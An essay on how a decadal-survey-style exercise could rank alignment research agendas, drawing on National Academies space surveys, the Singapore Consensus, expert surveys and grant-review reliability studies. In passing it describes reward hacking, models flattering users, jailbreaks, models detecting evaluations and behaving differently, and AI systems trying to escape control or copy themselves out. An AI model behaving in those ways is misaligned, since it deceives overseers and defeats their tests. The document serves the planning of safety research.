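# Design options for a decadal-style exercise to prioritize alignment research

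## What a decadal-style exercise is and what alignment research has instead

A decadal survey is a study in which a scientific field agrees on a ranked programme of work for about the next ten years, at the request of the agencies that fund it. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, usually run these studies. Astronomers produced the first, a plan for ground-based telescopes, in 1964, and planetary scientists, Earth scientists and solar physicists later adopted the format. In a decadal-style exercise for alignment research, a much younger field, a panel of experts would rank competing lines of work by priority for a funder that intends to act on the ranking.

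Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to flatter them. A coding system rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Some researchers look for training methods that prevent such behaviour, and others build tests and monitors to detect it.

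The boundaries of alignment research are unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. It adds that current work in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. Jailbreaks show why the definition matters for a ranking. A model tricked into explaining how to commit a crime is doing what the user intended but not what the developer intended. Whoever commissions the exercise has to decide whether research on jailbreaks competes for the same money as research on models that deceive everyone.

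The exercise would rank research agendas, which are connected programmes of alignment work with a stated problem, method and intended result. In debate, for example, the problem is how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, the method is to have strong systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, and the intended result is for the judge to reach the right answer more often than when judging alone.

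### How a decadal survey runs

*The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (National Academies, 2015) describes how a survey is carried out, based on the four most recent surveys at the time. One or more agencies, most often NASA and the National Science Foundation, ask the Academies for a survey. The agencies and the Academies then negotiate a statement of task, which defines the questions the survey must answer and what lies outside its scope. This step alone can take a year. The Academies appoint a survey committee of 15 to 20 senior people and topic panels of 10 to 15 specialists each, which work under the committee. Researchers submit white papers, short documents that argue for a question or a project. The 2011 planetary survey received 199 white papers from more than 1,600 authors. Each panel draws up a ranked programme for its own area, and an outside contractor estimates the cost and risk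 of the large missions. The committee then ranks priorities across the whole discipline and recommends one programme in a single report. After external review, the report is published about 18 to 24 months after work began. Partway through the decade, a midterm review compares the agencies' progress with the programme.

Two details of this sequence matter for anyone who wants to copy it. First, the agencies that pay for a survey commit to a strong link between its programme and their own later work, so the ranking goes to organizations with a budget to act on it. Second, the reviewers check that the conclusions have support and that the report answers the statement of task without going beyond it, but they do not second-guess the committee's judgement, so the ranking's credibility depends on the standing of the committee members.

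The Academies' own assessment of the survey process was very favorable. Their committee found no evidence of widespread dissatisfaction with how surveys set priorities, and nobody who spoke to it called the outcome arbitrary. But the Academies were assessing their own signature product, and NASA, their main customer, paid for the assessment. This doesn't make the description of the steps less reliable, but it is a reason for more caution about the claim that the steps produce good rankings.

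### What alignment funders can pick up today

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have completed a decadal-style exercise for alignment research or published a full proposal for one.

The National Academies have worked on subjects related to alignment, but not in the decadal format. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study supported by Open Philanthropy, sets out a research agenda for machine learning in settings where errors can do serious harm. This field overlaps with alignment but is not the same. The Academies also list an issue paper, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, as in progress.

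A funder in alignment research instead finds many priority lists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper et al., 2025) drew on at least thirteen earlier frameworks, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one each from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The last three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. There is also one numerical ranking, from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It asked 53 specialists to rate research areas on importance and on tractability, meaning how likely money and time are to produce useful progress.

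The Singapore Consensus, now in its second edition, is the broadest attempt to combine the field's research agendas into one document. The first edition came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. An eight-member planning committee prepared a consultation draft, participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the final version is dated 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. The second edition came out in July 2026, after a meeting on 18 and 19 May. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and a 14-member steering committee, which included all eight members of the earlier committee.

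Academics form the core of the steering committee, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Yao. The committee also has an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a member from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The wider list of contributors includes people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as from campaign groups and government institutes in Britain, Japan and Korea. All of them took part as individuals. The writers circulated an updated draft to the committee and the participants and revised it over several rounds, aiming to state points of broad consensus.

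That is an impressive range of people to get behind one text. How far does the text rank anything?

The 2026 edition selects priorities but does not rank them. It divides technical safety research into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience, with 21 subsections under those four headings (by a count of its table of contents and sub-headings). It emphasises three groups of priorities as critical in light of the past year: prevention of misuse and resilience to it, safety for models whose weights anyone can download, and better evaluation, alignment and control methods for AI systems that resist oversight. A separate part for policymakers sorts the directions that experts judge most urgent into seven policy areas. Without a ranking, a funder who can afford only two of the three emphasised groups gets no help in choosing which to drop.

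The same holds within the policy area closest to alignment research, which covers loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. The document lists six lines of work there, including evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and keeping a model's written reasoning honest enough to monitor. Any of the six could be the best use of the next ten million dollars. Most of the other policy areas, such as cyber misuse, biological security and child safety, lie largely outside alignment as defined above, so a funder with an alignment budget would first have to collect the relevant parts from several chapters.

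Casper and colleagues do not estimate the budget, staff or compute that any line of research would need. They note only that experiments on curating a model's initial training data can be expensive and slow. Each of the 21 subsections opens with short notes on recent developments, advantages and challenges, which give a rough sense of tractability. For example, they report that methods for proving quantitative safety guarantees are not yet practical for frontier systems, and that the practical value of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, remains unclear. These notes are useful, but they are written as prose, with no common scale for comparing subsections.

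The conclusion says only that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research objectives. It doesn't name those who disagree or say what they would have put first. There are also signs of disagreement in the note on scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate. The note lists as an advantage that these techniques can support a developer's case that a system is safe. The next line warns that they are not uniquely useful for safety and may increase risk if developers use them to build systems beyond what people can monitor. A funder's decision on this work depends largely on how to weigh those two points, but the text doesn't show how many contributors lean each way.

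The organisers set out to find agreement and found a good deal of it, so it would be unfair to call the lack of a ranking a failure. Leaving the order open was probably also one of the concessions needed to get competing companies and governments into the same document, though this is an inference that the document does not state. The result would be a good starting list for a ranking exercise. It also lacks a commissioner in the decadal sense. The writers hope to inform research funding, but no agency or foundation commits in the document to following it.

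### Where the comparison with space science breaks down

Space missions have specifications, which alignment agendas usually lack. Engineers can estimate a mission's cost and risks from its proposed spacecraft, instruments and launch vehicle. Survey rankings have depended on such estimates more than an outsider might expect. For the 2010 astronomy survey, five panels identified scientific priorities without regard to missions. They produced 20 questions and six areas ripe for discovery, all of equal priority, and did not want to rank them further. The survey set an order only after considering what particular telescopes could do to address those questions and at what price. The National Academies later considered whether surveys should rank scientific goals first and missions afterwards, but their committee rejected the idea as undesirable and impossible. On whether habitable planets matter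 more than the growth of black holes, it wrote: "Who can say? Anyone. Who can know? No one." Hardware remained central in the seventh astronomy survey. *Astronomy's newest 10-year plan focuses on alien Earths*, from Stanford News, reports that the survey recommended several ambitious new observatories and missions.

Alignment agendas look a lot like those 20 questions. The main goal that Casper and colleagues set for safety-focused interpretability research is to find out whether new techniques offer practical advantages over existing ones. That goal comes with no design whose cost a panel could estimate, and finding no advantage would be a good result. If the astronomers' experience carries over, a panel that tries to rank alignment problems in the abstract will stall, and the exercise will need an equivalent of the mission, which would be a defined piece of work with a team, a budget and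 a result by which to judge it.

The contrast can be overstated. The James Webb Space Telescope and the Curiosity rover both cost far more than early studies suggested, and the Academies now advise surveys to treat most missions as "reference missions", proof that the science can be done somehow within a certain price range. Condensed-matter physics and plasma physics have also had studies that resemble decadal surveys. The Academies' committee listed these studies without examining how well they worked, so they show only that people have tried the format outside the observational space sciences.

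AI systems also change far faster than anything a space survey covers. A space survey's statement of task is meant to stay relevant for a decade. In the 13 months between the two Singapore meetings, some frontier models began to recognise when they were being evaluated and to act differently as a result. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Developers also began using their own models throughout their organisations, including for safety evaluation and oversight, which made the reliability of AI overseers a pressing practical question. A ranking from early 2025 that put most of the money into conventional behavioural tests would have needed revision before a decadal survey on the usual schedule had been published.

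However, both editions have chapters on risk assessment, development and control, and these still cover loss-of-control assessment, specification and verification. The larger structural change was that societal resilience went from a subsection to a chapter. The evidence is thin, since the two documents are a year apart and share some writers, but it suggests that a ranking of broad problems would go out of date more slowly than a ranking of methods. But the astronomers found that they could not rank broad problems.

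The companies that build the models hold much of the knowledge, and they have a stake in which research gets priority. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) observes that much of the critical technical expertise, once held by government laboratories, is now in universities, startups and leading AI companies. It adds that industry partners can share the computing power and frontier models that research needs. Casper and colleagues write that developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight. They also write that secure ways to give outside testers deeper access are technically feasible, but that practice lags behind.

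The stake is commercial because risk assessments help decide whether a company may deploy a system that cost billions of dollars. A panel that ranks evaluation methods is therefore ranking tests its members' employers may have to pass. Some safety research also improves products. Casper and colleagues warn about "safetywashing", the use of safety as a motive for work that brings no net safety benefit. Their warning appears in the chapter on overseeing highly capable systems, an area where frontier developers have an obvious interest.

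Decadal surveys also have to deal with self-interest. The people who sit on them lead the field whose projects compete, and Congress required independent cost estimates to check the budgets that mission advocates put forward. An agency can have a contractor review a spacecraft design, but outsiders can check a claim about a frontier developer's unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. An alignment panel without company researchers would therefore judge some agendas with little knowledge of the systems they concern. Including those researchers would give votes to people whose employers gain or lose by the result.

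## How agendas are gathered, defined and scored

Before a panel votes, other people word the question, choose the candidate agendas, divide the field into items and pick a scale. These choices help settle the outcome. Several groups have tried parts of this work for alignment research, and their results show where it is difficult.

### Wording the question and calling for candidates

The National Academies advise anyone drafting a decadal survey's statement of task to read the previous survey's statement. Alignment research has no previous decadal survey, but it has questionnaires, which differ on points that a commissioner has to settle first.

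An expert could reasonably name different work depending on the resources they are told to assume. In their 2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues asked what an extra $10 million could achieve in two years. Interviewers for MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* also set a two-year horizon, but told 48 experts to assume unlimited money and talent.

The size of the harm varies even more. O'Brien and colleagues counted an area as important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the top of its scale at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Under the lower threshold, an agenda meant to keep people in control of AI and an agenda meant to prevent one bad industrial accident can both get the top score. If the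 panel should distinguish between them, the statement of task has to specify the scale of harm as well as the sum and the period.

The National Academies also want the statement to specify how far the survey should review existing programmes. This clause would be contentious in alignment research, because if the survey covered only new work, teams that already have funding would not have to compete.

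An open call then brings in ideas that the panel members would miss, which is why the National Academies recommend white papers together with invited presentations. O'Brien and colleagues did not use an open call for their 2025 survey. They took their first list of areas mainly from a 2024 review of problems in language-model safety and refined it in talks with about 15 experts. The final list had 105 areas, but respondents still named 16 research directions that were missing.

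Someone has to read all the white papers, and an alignment panel should expect many more than the planetary scientists' 199 because a language model can now draft a plausible proposal in minutes. It would help to limit each lead author to one paper and to require a fixed form covering the problem, the method, the intended result and the finding that would persuade its authors to stop. The form is a suggestion, and no decadal survey is known to have tested it.

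### Questions, agendas or funding packages

The next step is to turn the collected papers into items that a panel can compare. In the supervision of strong AI systems, for example, the research question is how people can check the work of systems more capable than they are. Debate is one agenda for answering it. A funding package might provide a particular team with $4 million over three years to test whether debate helps reviewers catch planted errors in software.

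A ranking of research questions doesn't show whether anyone knows how to make progress on them, and the astronomers' 20 questions stalled on this problem. Questions do have the advantage of favouring no particular team.

A ranking of agendas doesn't show how much to spend on each one or where they overlap. If debate comes third, a funder still doesn't know whether to spend $2 million or $50 million on it, or whether a fifth team would add anything to the first four. O'Brien and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI agents and control mechanisms for untrusted models as separate areas, but they note that AI control, a programme for keeping systems safe even if they try to escape control, belongs to one and overlaps with the other.

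When a panel gives a funding package a low score, it is unclear whether the panel doubts the idea, the team or the price. Scoring packages also favors groups that can already afford to write a detailed plan. The National Academies noticed a related problem in space surveys, where over-defining missions to get more accurate costs can stifle creative approaches. They therefore recommend stating the goals and leaving the designs open for cheaper missions that teams compete to build.

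For alignment research, the agenda looks like the best unit to rank. Each agenda would have one reference package whose cost outside estimators could assess, though small grants could do without one. This is an inference from space science, and the approach only works if the agendas are similar in size.

It is easy to define research areas too broadly or too narrowly. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas in the 2025 survey concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the list has separate entries for evaluations of chemical and biological weapons, cyber capabilities, deception and so on. O'Brien and colleagues read the results as a preference for practical evaluation over theory, but the same opinions would have filled one place in the top ten instead of six if the list had combined these evaluations into a single entry.

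### What the 2025 survey measured

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The importance statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

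The first five rows below are the highest-scoring areas. Respondents considered the other nine important but hard to advance with that much money and time.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
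| Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or recognise their situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
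| Mechanistic understanding of model reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |
| Security of model weights and keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.00 |
| Eliciting what a model knows but does not report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
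| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |

O'Brien and colleagues count eight hard areas in their summary but list nine in their results. They call these areas "not tractable" at two years and $10 million, which is too strong. A score of 3 is neutral on this scale, and only two of the nine areas average below it. The specialists were closer to undecided on the rest. Most of the nine are security engineering, so few are areas an alignment funder would consider.

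Mechanistic understanding of reasoning, the study of how a model arrives at its answers internally, is on both of the survey's lists, ranking twelfth among the 15 most promising areas and third among the hard ones. The stated cut-off for a promising area was 4 on both scales, but this area scored 3.50 on tractability, and another of the 15 also fell short.

A bigger problem is that so few people rated each area. Capability forecasting came first based on three opinions about its importance and four about its tractability. All three people strongly agreed that it is important. If one of them had only agreed, it would have dropped to third place, and if that person had answered "neutral", to sixth. Across the survey, 53 people gave 546 assessments, about five per area, and 29 areas had too few answers to score. The detection of hidden capabilities came sixth with 18.59, which is probably the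 most reliable score near the top because that area had the most raters, 16.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take their survey, and about 10% took part. The core of the invitation list was researchers who had written the papers used as examples of each area, and respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise. This is a good way to get informed answers, but many people probably rated their own line of work, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. Each area also had its own group of raters, so an area with generous raters could score higher than one with stricter raters.

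Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. This is a weak signal, not the strong one O'Brien and colleagues take it to be, because people who have spent years on a problem, as these respondents had, usually think that it matters and that more money would help.

Multiplying the averages also relies on assumptions that the answers don't support. An agreement scale is ordinal, which means it ranks answers without fixing the distances between them. Averaging assumes equal steps, so that going from "neutral" to "agree" counts as much as going from "agree" to "strongly agree". Multiplying two averages also assumes that the scale has a true zero.

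The survey numbers its answers from 1 to 5, and the choice of starting number affects the ranking. Mechanistic understanding of reasoning scores 5.00 × 3.50 = 17.50, just ahead of evaluation methodology with 4.14 × 4.20 = 17.40. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, every average would fall by one. The scores would become 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 and 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.05, and the two areas would swap places.

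The two statements also assume different degrees of success. Importance refers to a full solution that developers have put into practice, while tractability refers to significant advances. Their product therefore combines the value of solving the whole problem with people's confidence in solving part of it, so it isn't a true expected benefit. This may not matter much for monitoring tools, since half a solution still catches some failures, but half of a mathematical proof that a system is safe may be worth nothing. A panel could avoid the problem by asking its members to estimate, with a range, the share of a risk that a given sum of money would remove, or simply to rank the agendas.

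### Repeated rounds and open interviews

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming the world carries on as before and once assuming it makes pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

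This design fixes several weaknesses of a one-off survey. Spreading points lets an expert express uncertainty, which a single tick on a scale can't do. Repeated rounds help separate real disagreement from misread definitions. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the least-covered risk had about twice as many raters as the best-covered area in the 2025 survey. For their questions on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. An alignment panel could adopt a similar rule before it starts scoring.

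Even with this many people, dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between developers or states tie for the highest severity, both averaging 3.49 out of 5. The estimated chance of catastrophe within five years is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for races, but the confidence intervals overlap.

The ratings are of limited use to a research funder mainly because the experts rated risks, and a funder has to choose between research agendas. The category of dangerous capabilities covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain malfunction, and its high score does not indicate whether debate or interpretability would reduce the danger. Races between companies also score near the top, and probably no alignment agenda would do much about them. A panel could use Delphi ratings of this kind to judge how much each threat matters, but it would still have to work out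 which agendas reduce which threats, and by how much.

Interviews are better at producing candidates. The Peregrine project interviewed 48 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office, several government AI safety institutes and elsewhere. They made 208 concrete proposals in eight domains, ranging from technical alignment research to crisis preparedness. The breadth of the ideas surprised MxSchons most, but it is what one would expect from a question that sets aside limits on money and people. Those limits are the reason for ranking anything, so the ranking had to come later, when senior participants at a retreat tested and prioritised the proposals.

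The methods would work better in sequence than as alternatives. Interviews could supply a first set of candidates, the call for white papers could add to it, and Delphi rounds could score the result. None of these steps would produce an outside cost estimate.

### Would another panel agree?

All these methods assume that careful experts will give the same agenda similar scores. Research on grant review gives some reason to doubt this. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They compared the ratings and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to the same group of 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the quality of the applications, in either their scores or their comments, or on what score a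 given number of strengths and weaknesses should produce. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it.

Statisticians measure this kind of agreement as inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The estimate from this experiment was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, based on 83 individual ratings.

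However, *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) points out that all 25 applications had won funding, so there was little variation in quality for reviewers to detect. Across the full range of applications at the NIH and at the American Institute of Biological Sciences, reliability was above 0.6. This figure seems to be for the average of several reviewers' scores. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, by the same researchers, gives estimates of 0.37 and 0.43 for a single reviewer at the biological institute, depending on the statistical method.

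The objection is sound, but it doesn't help an alignment panel much, because by the final round the weak candidates are gone and the panel has to choose among good proposals, as Pier's reviewers did. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found the same contrast using a hypothetical funding cut-off. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but on only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

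Averaging more reviews makes a score more reliable. If a single review has reliability r, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k reviews is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found r between 0.18 and 0.29. At those values, it takes 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

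Nobody has measured how well alignment specialists agree. If they agree about as well as the Norwegian reviewers, five ratings per area would give a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Raising all 105 areas to 0.75 would take between 840 and 1,470 ratings. A list of 40 agendas would need 320 to 560, and O'Brien and colleagues collected 546 with a volunteer survey. Shortening the list is therefore probably the easiest way to get a more reliable ranking.

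Choosing more specialised raters is unlikely to help as much. Hesselberg and colleagues expected subject experts to agree more than ordinary panel members, but the experts disagreed about 15% more, possibly because they see more in a proposal to argue about. Alignment agendas are also vaguer than grant applications, which leaves more room for argument.

Discussion increases agreement within a panel without making its verdict repeatable. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents figures from the same research group on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. These were also funded applications, so the same caution applies. Still, the result casts doubt on treating a panel's unanimity as evidence that its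 ranking is right. A commissioner could test this by giving two separate panels the same 20 agendas and publishing how well their rankings match.

### A list, tiers or budget shares

Scores this uncertain make a numbered list hard to defend, but readers will look for one anyway. The National Academies concluded in 2015 that many stakeholders expect a single, unified list, and that without one "the closest thing to it will be used—more often, misused". O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results of their 2025 survey as directional, but printing the scores to two decimal places invites this kind of misuse. A funder in a hurry could see weapons evaluations at 20.22 and deception evaluations at 20.19 and conclude that weapons evaluations are the higher priority.

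A single ranked list is valuable because it shows a funder what to cut, but it doesn't show how far apart neighbouring items are. It also treats each item separately, so a funder who works down from the top may end up with five versions of the same idea. Balance across a programme is a high priority in space surveys, and a list of individual scores can't capture it.

Tiers fit the evidence on reviewers better, since people agree more readily on what is weak than on what is best. Within a tier, the funder can choose on other grounds, such as which teams are available, or even draw lots. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her co-authors recommended that funders remove the weaker proposals and pick among the rest at random. The drawback of tiers is that most arguments will be about the boundary between them. And if the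 top tier costs more than the budget, the funder still has several priorities and no order among them, as with the Singapore Consensus.

Under the budget-share method, each panel member would divide a fixed sum among the agendas, and the panel would publish the average. This shows how strongly members prefer some agendas over others and lets them build a balanced programme. But averaging tends to give every agenda something, because almost every agenda has a supporter, and members with a stake in an agenda can skew the average. Some shares may be too small to be useful. For example, 2% of $10 million is $200,000, which may not pay for a team. The shares also apply only to the sum that members divided.

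The best output for alignment research is probably a set of tiers and the panel's own worked budgets, such as what it would fund with $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The budgets would give readers the list they want, in a form the panel has considered. If an agenda appears only in the largest budget, funders also learn that it needs scale, which the hard areas in the 2025 survey could only suggest.

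The National Academies suggest that surveys sometimes also record the projects the committee considered but did not prioritise, and why. In alignment research, where new agendas appear every few months, such a record would let a funder see whether the panel rejected an agenda or never received a paper on it.

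## Who estimates cost and tractability, and how

If each agenda has a reference package, someone has to estimate the package's cost and chance of success. The team behind the package knows the most about both, but it also wants the funding. Space science had this problem with mission budgets, and its decadal surveys now pay an outside contractor to check those budgets.

### Why project budgets were not enough

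Space missions often cost far more than their first budgets. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) compared earlier studies, which found average cost growth ranging from 23% to 77%. The mean across the studies was 51%, although one of them covered military programmes.

The range is wide partly because the studies measure cost growth from different starting points. For the Chandra X-ray telescope, two studies that measured from the preliminary design phase found growth of 5% and −2%. A third measured from the start of the project and found 194%, before NASA cut back the design. Decadal surveys work with very early estimates, so the higher figures are probably a better guide for survey panels.

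The overruns were also uneven. In a set of 40 missions, 11 accounted for 80% of the extra spending, while 19 had cost growth below 15%. This unevenness damages a ranking because a panel that compares a realistic budget with an optimistic one may pick the wrong mission. If every budget grew by half, the missions would keep their order.

Competition encourages optimistic estimates. *NRC Calls For Vigilance in Cost Estimating*, a SpacePolicyOnline article, quotes the Council's committee as finding that the system "incentivizes overly optimistic expectations regarding cost and schedule". The National Academies also saw that teams were discouraged from budgeting for setbacks, especially in the most ambitious missions.

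Alignment research has no comparable record of cost overruns, and underestimates would be harder to detect. A half-built satellite is useless, so when the budget proves too small, NASA has to find more money, simplify the design or cancel. A research team with a $4 million grant usually stops when the money runs out, so an optimistic budget leads to a smaller experiment or an unclear answer. Checking only whether alignment grants stayed within budget would therefore miss most underestimates.

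### How the outside estimate works

An independent cost and technical evaluation is an estimate of cost, readiness and risk made by people who neither propose nor rank the work. US law has called for such estimates in decadal surveys since 2008. To make these estimates, the National Academies hire the Aerospace Corporation, an engineering contractor that also evaluates NASA and military projects.

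The National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) describes the procedure in the latest astronomy survey. The survey's panels sent requests for information to the candidate projects, with a more detailed version for mature designs. They first considered each project's science, scope, costs and technical risks, and what the team could drop to save money. Aerospace then evaluated the large projects that interested the panels most.

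The contractor estimates the new project's cost from finished projects with similar parts, using several methods side by side. It also rates the technical risks and converts them into money and time. For example, if a spacecraft is likely to gain weight during development, the estimate includes the cost of a bigger rocket. A simulation then combines many possible setbacks into a curve showing the chance of finishing within any given budget.

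The panels received the cost at the 70% point of that curve alongside the project's own estimate. They also received risk ratings, the design's spare mass and power, and the past projects Aerospace had used for comparison, so that panel members could object to a bad comparison.

In the National Research Council's 2010 astronomy survey, *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics*, the contractor's cost estimates for three large space missions averaged 55% more than the projects' own. The contractor estimated that the original budgets had only a 10 to 15% chance of being enough.

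The survey was arranged to protect the contractor's independence. Aerospace was a consultant to the Council and not part of the survey committee. Committee members supplied technical information and commented on drafts, but the contractor alone was responsible for the final estimate, which the committee then had to decide whether to accept. In the latest planetary survey, *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (National Academies, 2023), the contractor also did not reconcile its figures with the project teams, a step that some other NASA reviews include.

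There is less evidence that the estimates are accurate. The 2010 survey checked them against about 40 finished missions of varying complexity and found a good match, but it used another Aerospace tool for the check. Matching past missions is also easier than predicting a new one. In 2015, a 14-member committee that included an Aerospace employee assessed decadal surveys, including this procedure, for the National Academies. It called the evaluation most useful as a "reasonableness check", which seems about right. The current name, technical risk and cost evaluation, puts risk before cost for the same reason.

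The 70% figure covers the budget and schedule, not the chance that a telescope will find life on another planet. This limit is acceptable for space surveys because a working telescope will produce useful observations of some kind. In alignment research, the largest unknown is often whether the idea will work, and the contractor's method does not address that.

### Pricing research without a spacecraft

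The method also needs a record of past projects, which Aerospace lacked for ground-based telescopes. For the 2010 survey, it started from each project's itemised costs and extrapolated from existing facilities where the new design differed. It could not independently check operating costs, so the committee estimated them. Some projects had too little information for a robust cost estimate, so Aerospace could assess only their readiness and risk. Ten years later, the evaluations of ground-based projects still left out operating costs, and panels brought in unpaid consultants to fill gaps.

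*Thriving in Space* (2023), the National Academies' survey of biology and physics research in space, came closer to pricing research itself. The panel began with a practical need, such as life-support systems that use living organisms to produce food, clean water and air. It turned this into research questions and then into about 500 experiments. For each experiment, it listed the equipment, the astronauts' time and the weight to carry up and down. Aerospace could then estimate the cost of the whole campaign from experience on the International Space Station.

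An alignment panel could follow the same steps, starting with a need and working out the questions, then the experiments, then the resources. But this would estimate only the cost of carrying out the plan, since 500 experiments cost about the same whether or not they lead to a working life-support system.

The table applies this approach to the three-year, $4 million debate package from the previous section. All the numbers are invented.

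| Input | What the team submits | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 staff years, $3 million | Pay and team sizes in finished projects |
| Compute and other costs | $500,000 for compute, $500,000 for paid reviewers | Number of runs, hours per run, current prices |
| Access to model internals | Permission to train a frontier model to debate | A developer's written agreement, or an open model that would do |
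| Time to a first decisive result | Nine months, when reviewers try debate against a single AI assistant | How long similar experiments took |
| Probability of success | 0.3 that debate helps reviewers catch at least 20% more errors | Forecasts from people outside the team |
| Failure | Less than a 5% improvement in two separate tests | Whether the tests are large enough to tell 5% from 20% |

Space missions have no priced equivalent of the access an alignment project may need. If a team has a 0.5 chance of getting permission and a 0.6 chance of success once permission is granted, its overall chance of success is 0.3. A funder that negotiates access before paying could double that to 0.6 without changing the research. The form should therefore ask for the two probabilities separately.

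The last row also needs care because a negative result can be worth paying for. If two good tests find that debate doesn't help, other funders can stop spending on it, but they learn very little if the team runs out of money before it can tell. A panel should ask how likely a positive, negative or unclear result is, and count only the money spent on an unclear result as wasted.

### Rough estimates first

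A survey doesn't have time to evaluate every concept in detail. The latest planetary survey considered 33 mission concepts and sent 17 to Aerospace, so nearly half went without a new outside estimate. In 2015, the National Academies recommended a two-step evaluation so that more concepts could remain under consideration. Most concepts would get a quick estimate of cost and risk early in the survey, accurate to within a factor of two or three. The contractor would then study in detail a few chosen for their cost, complexity, risk or importance.

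Part of this idea has already been tried. *TRACE* (Persinger 2019), a set of slides from the Aerospace Corporation, lists "binning estimates" for 20 to 30 barely defined concepts in the 2017 Earth science survey, along with evaluations of three proofs of concept.

With two steps, fewer concepts need a design specific enough for a contractor to price, which also limits the over-defining of missions that can stifle creative approaches. NASA's division directors complained that detailed designs put the agency in a "straightjacket" when budgets or technology changed. But when the statement of task for the 2013 solar survey ruled out specific mission designs, the contractor had difficulty pricing scientific objectives alone, so the survey had to sketch missions anyway.

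A sensible compromise for alignment packages would be to describe the work in detail up to the first decisive result and give only a range for everything after it. For example, a detailed plan for year three of work on debate would be unnecessary if debate failed its nine-month test.

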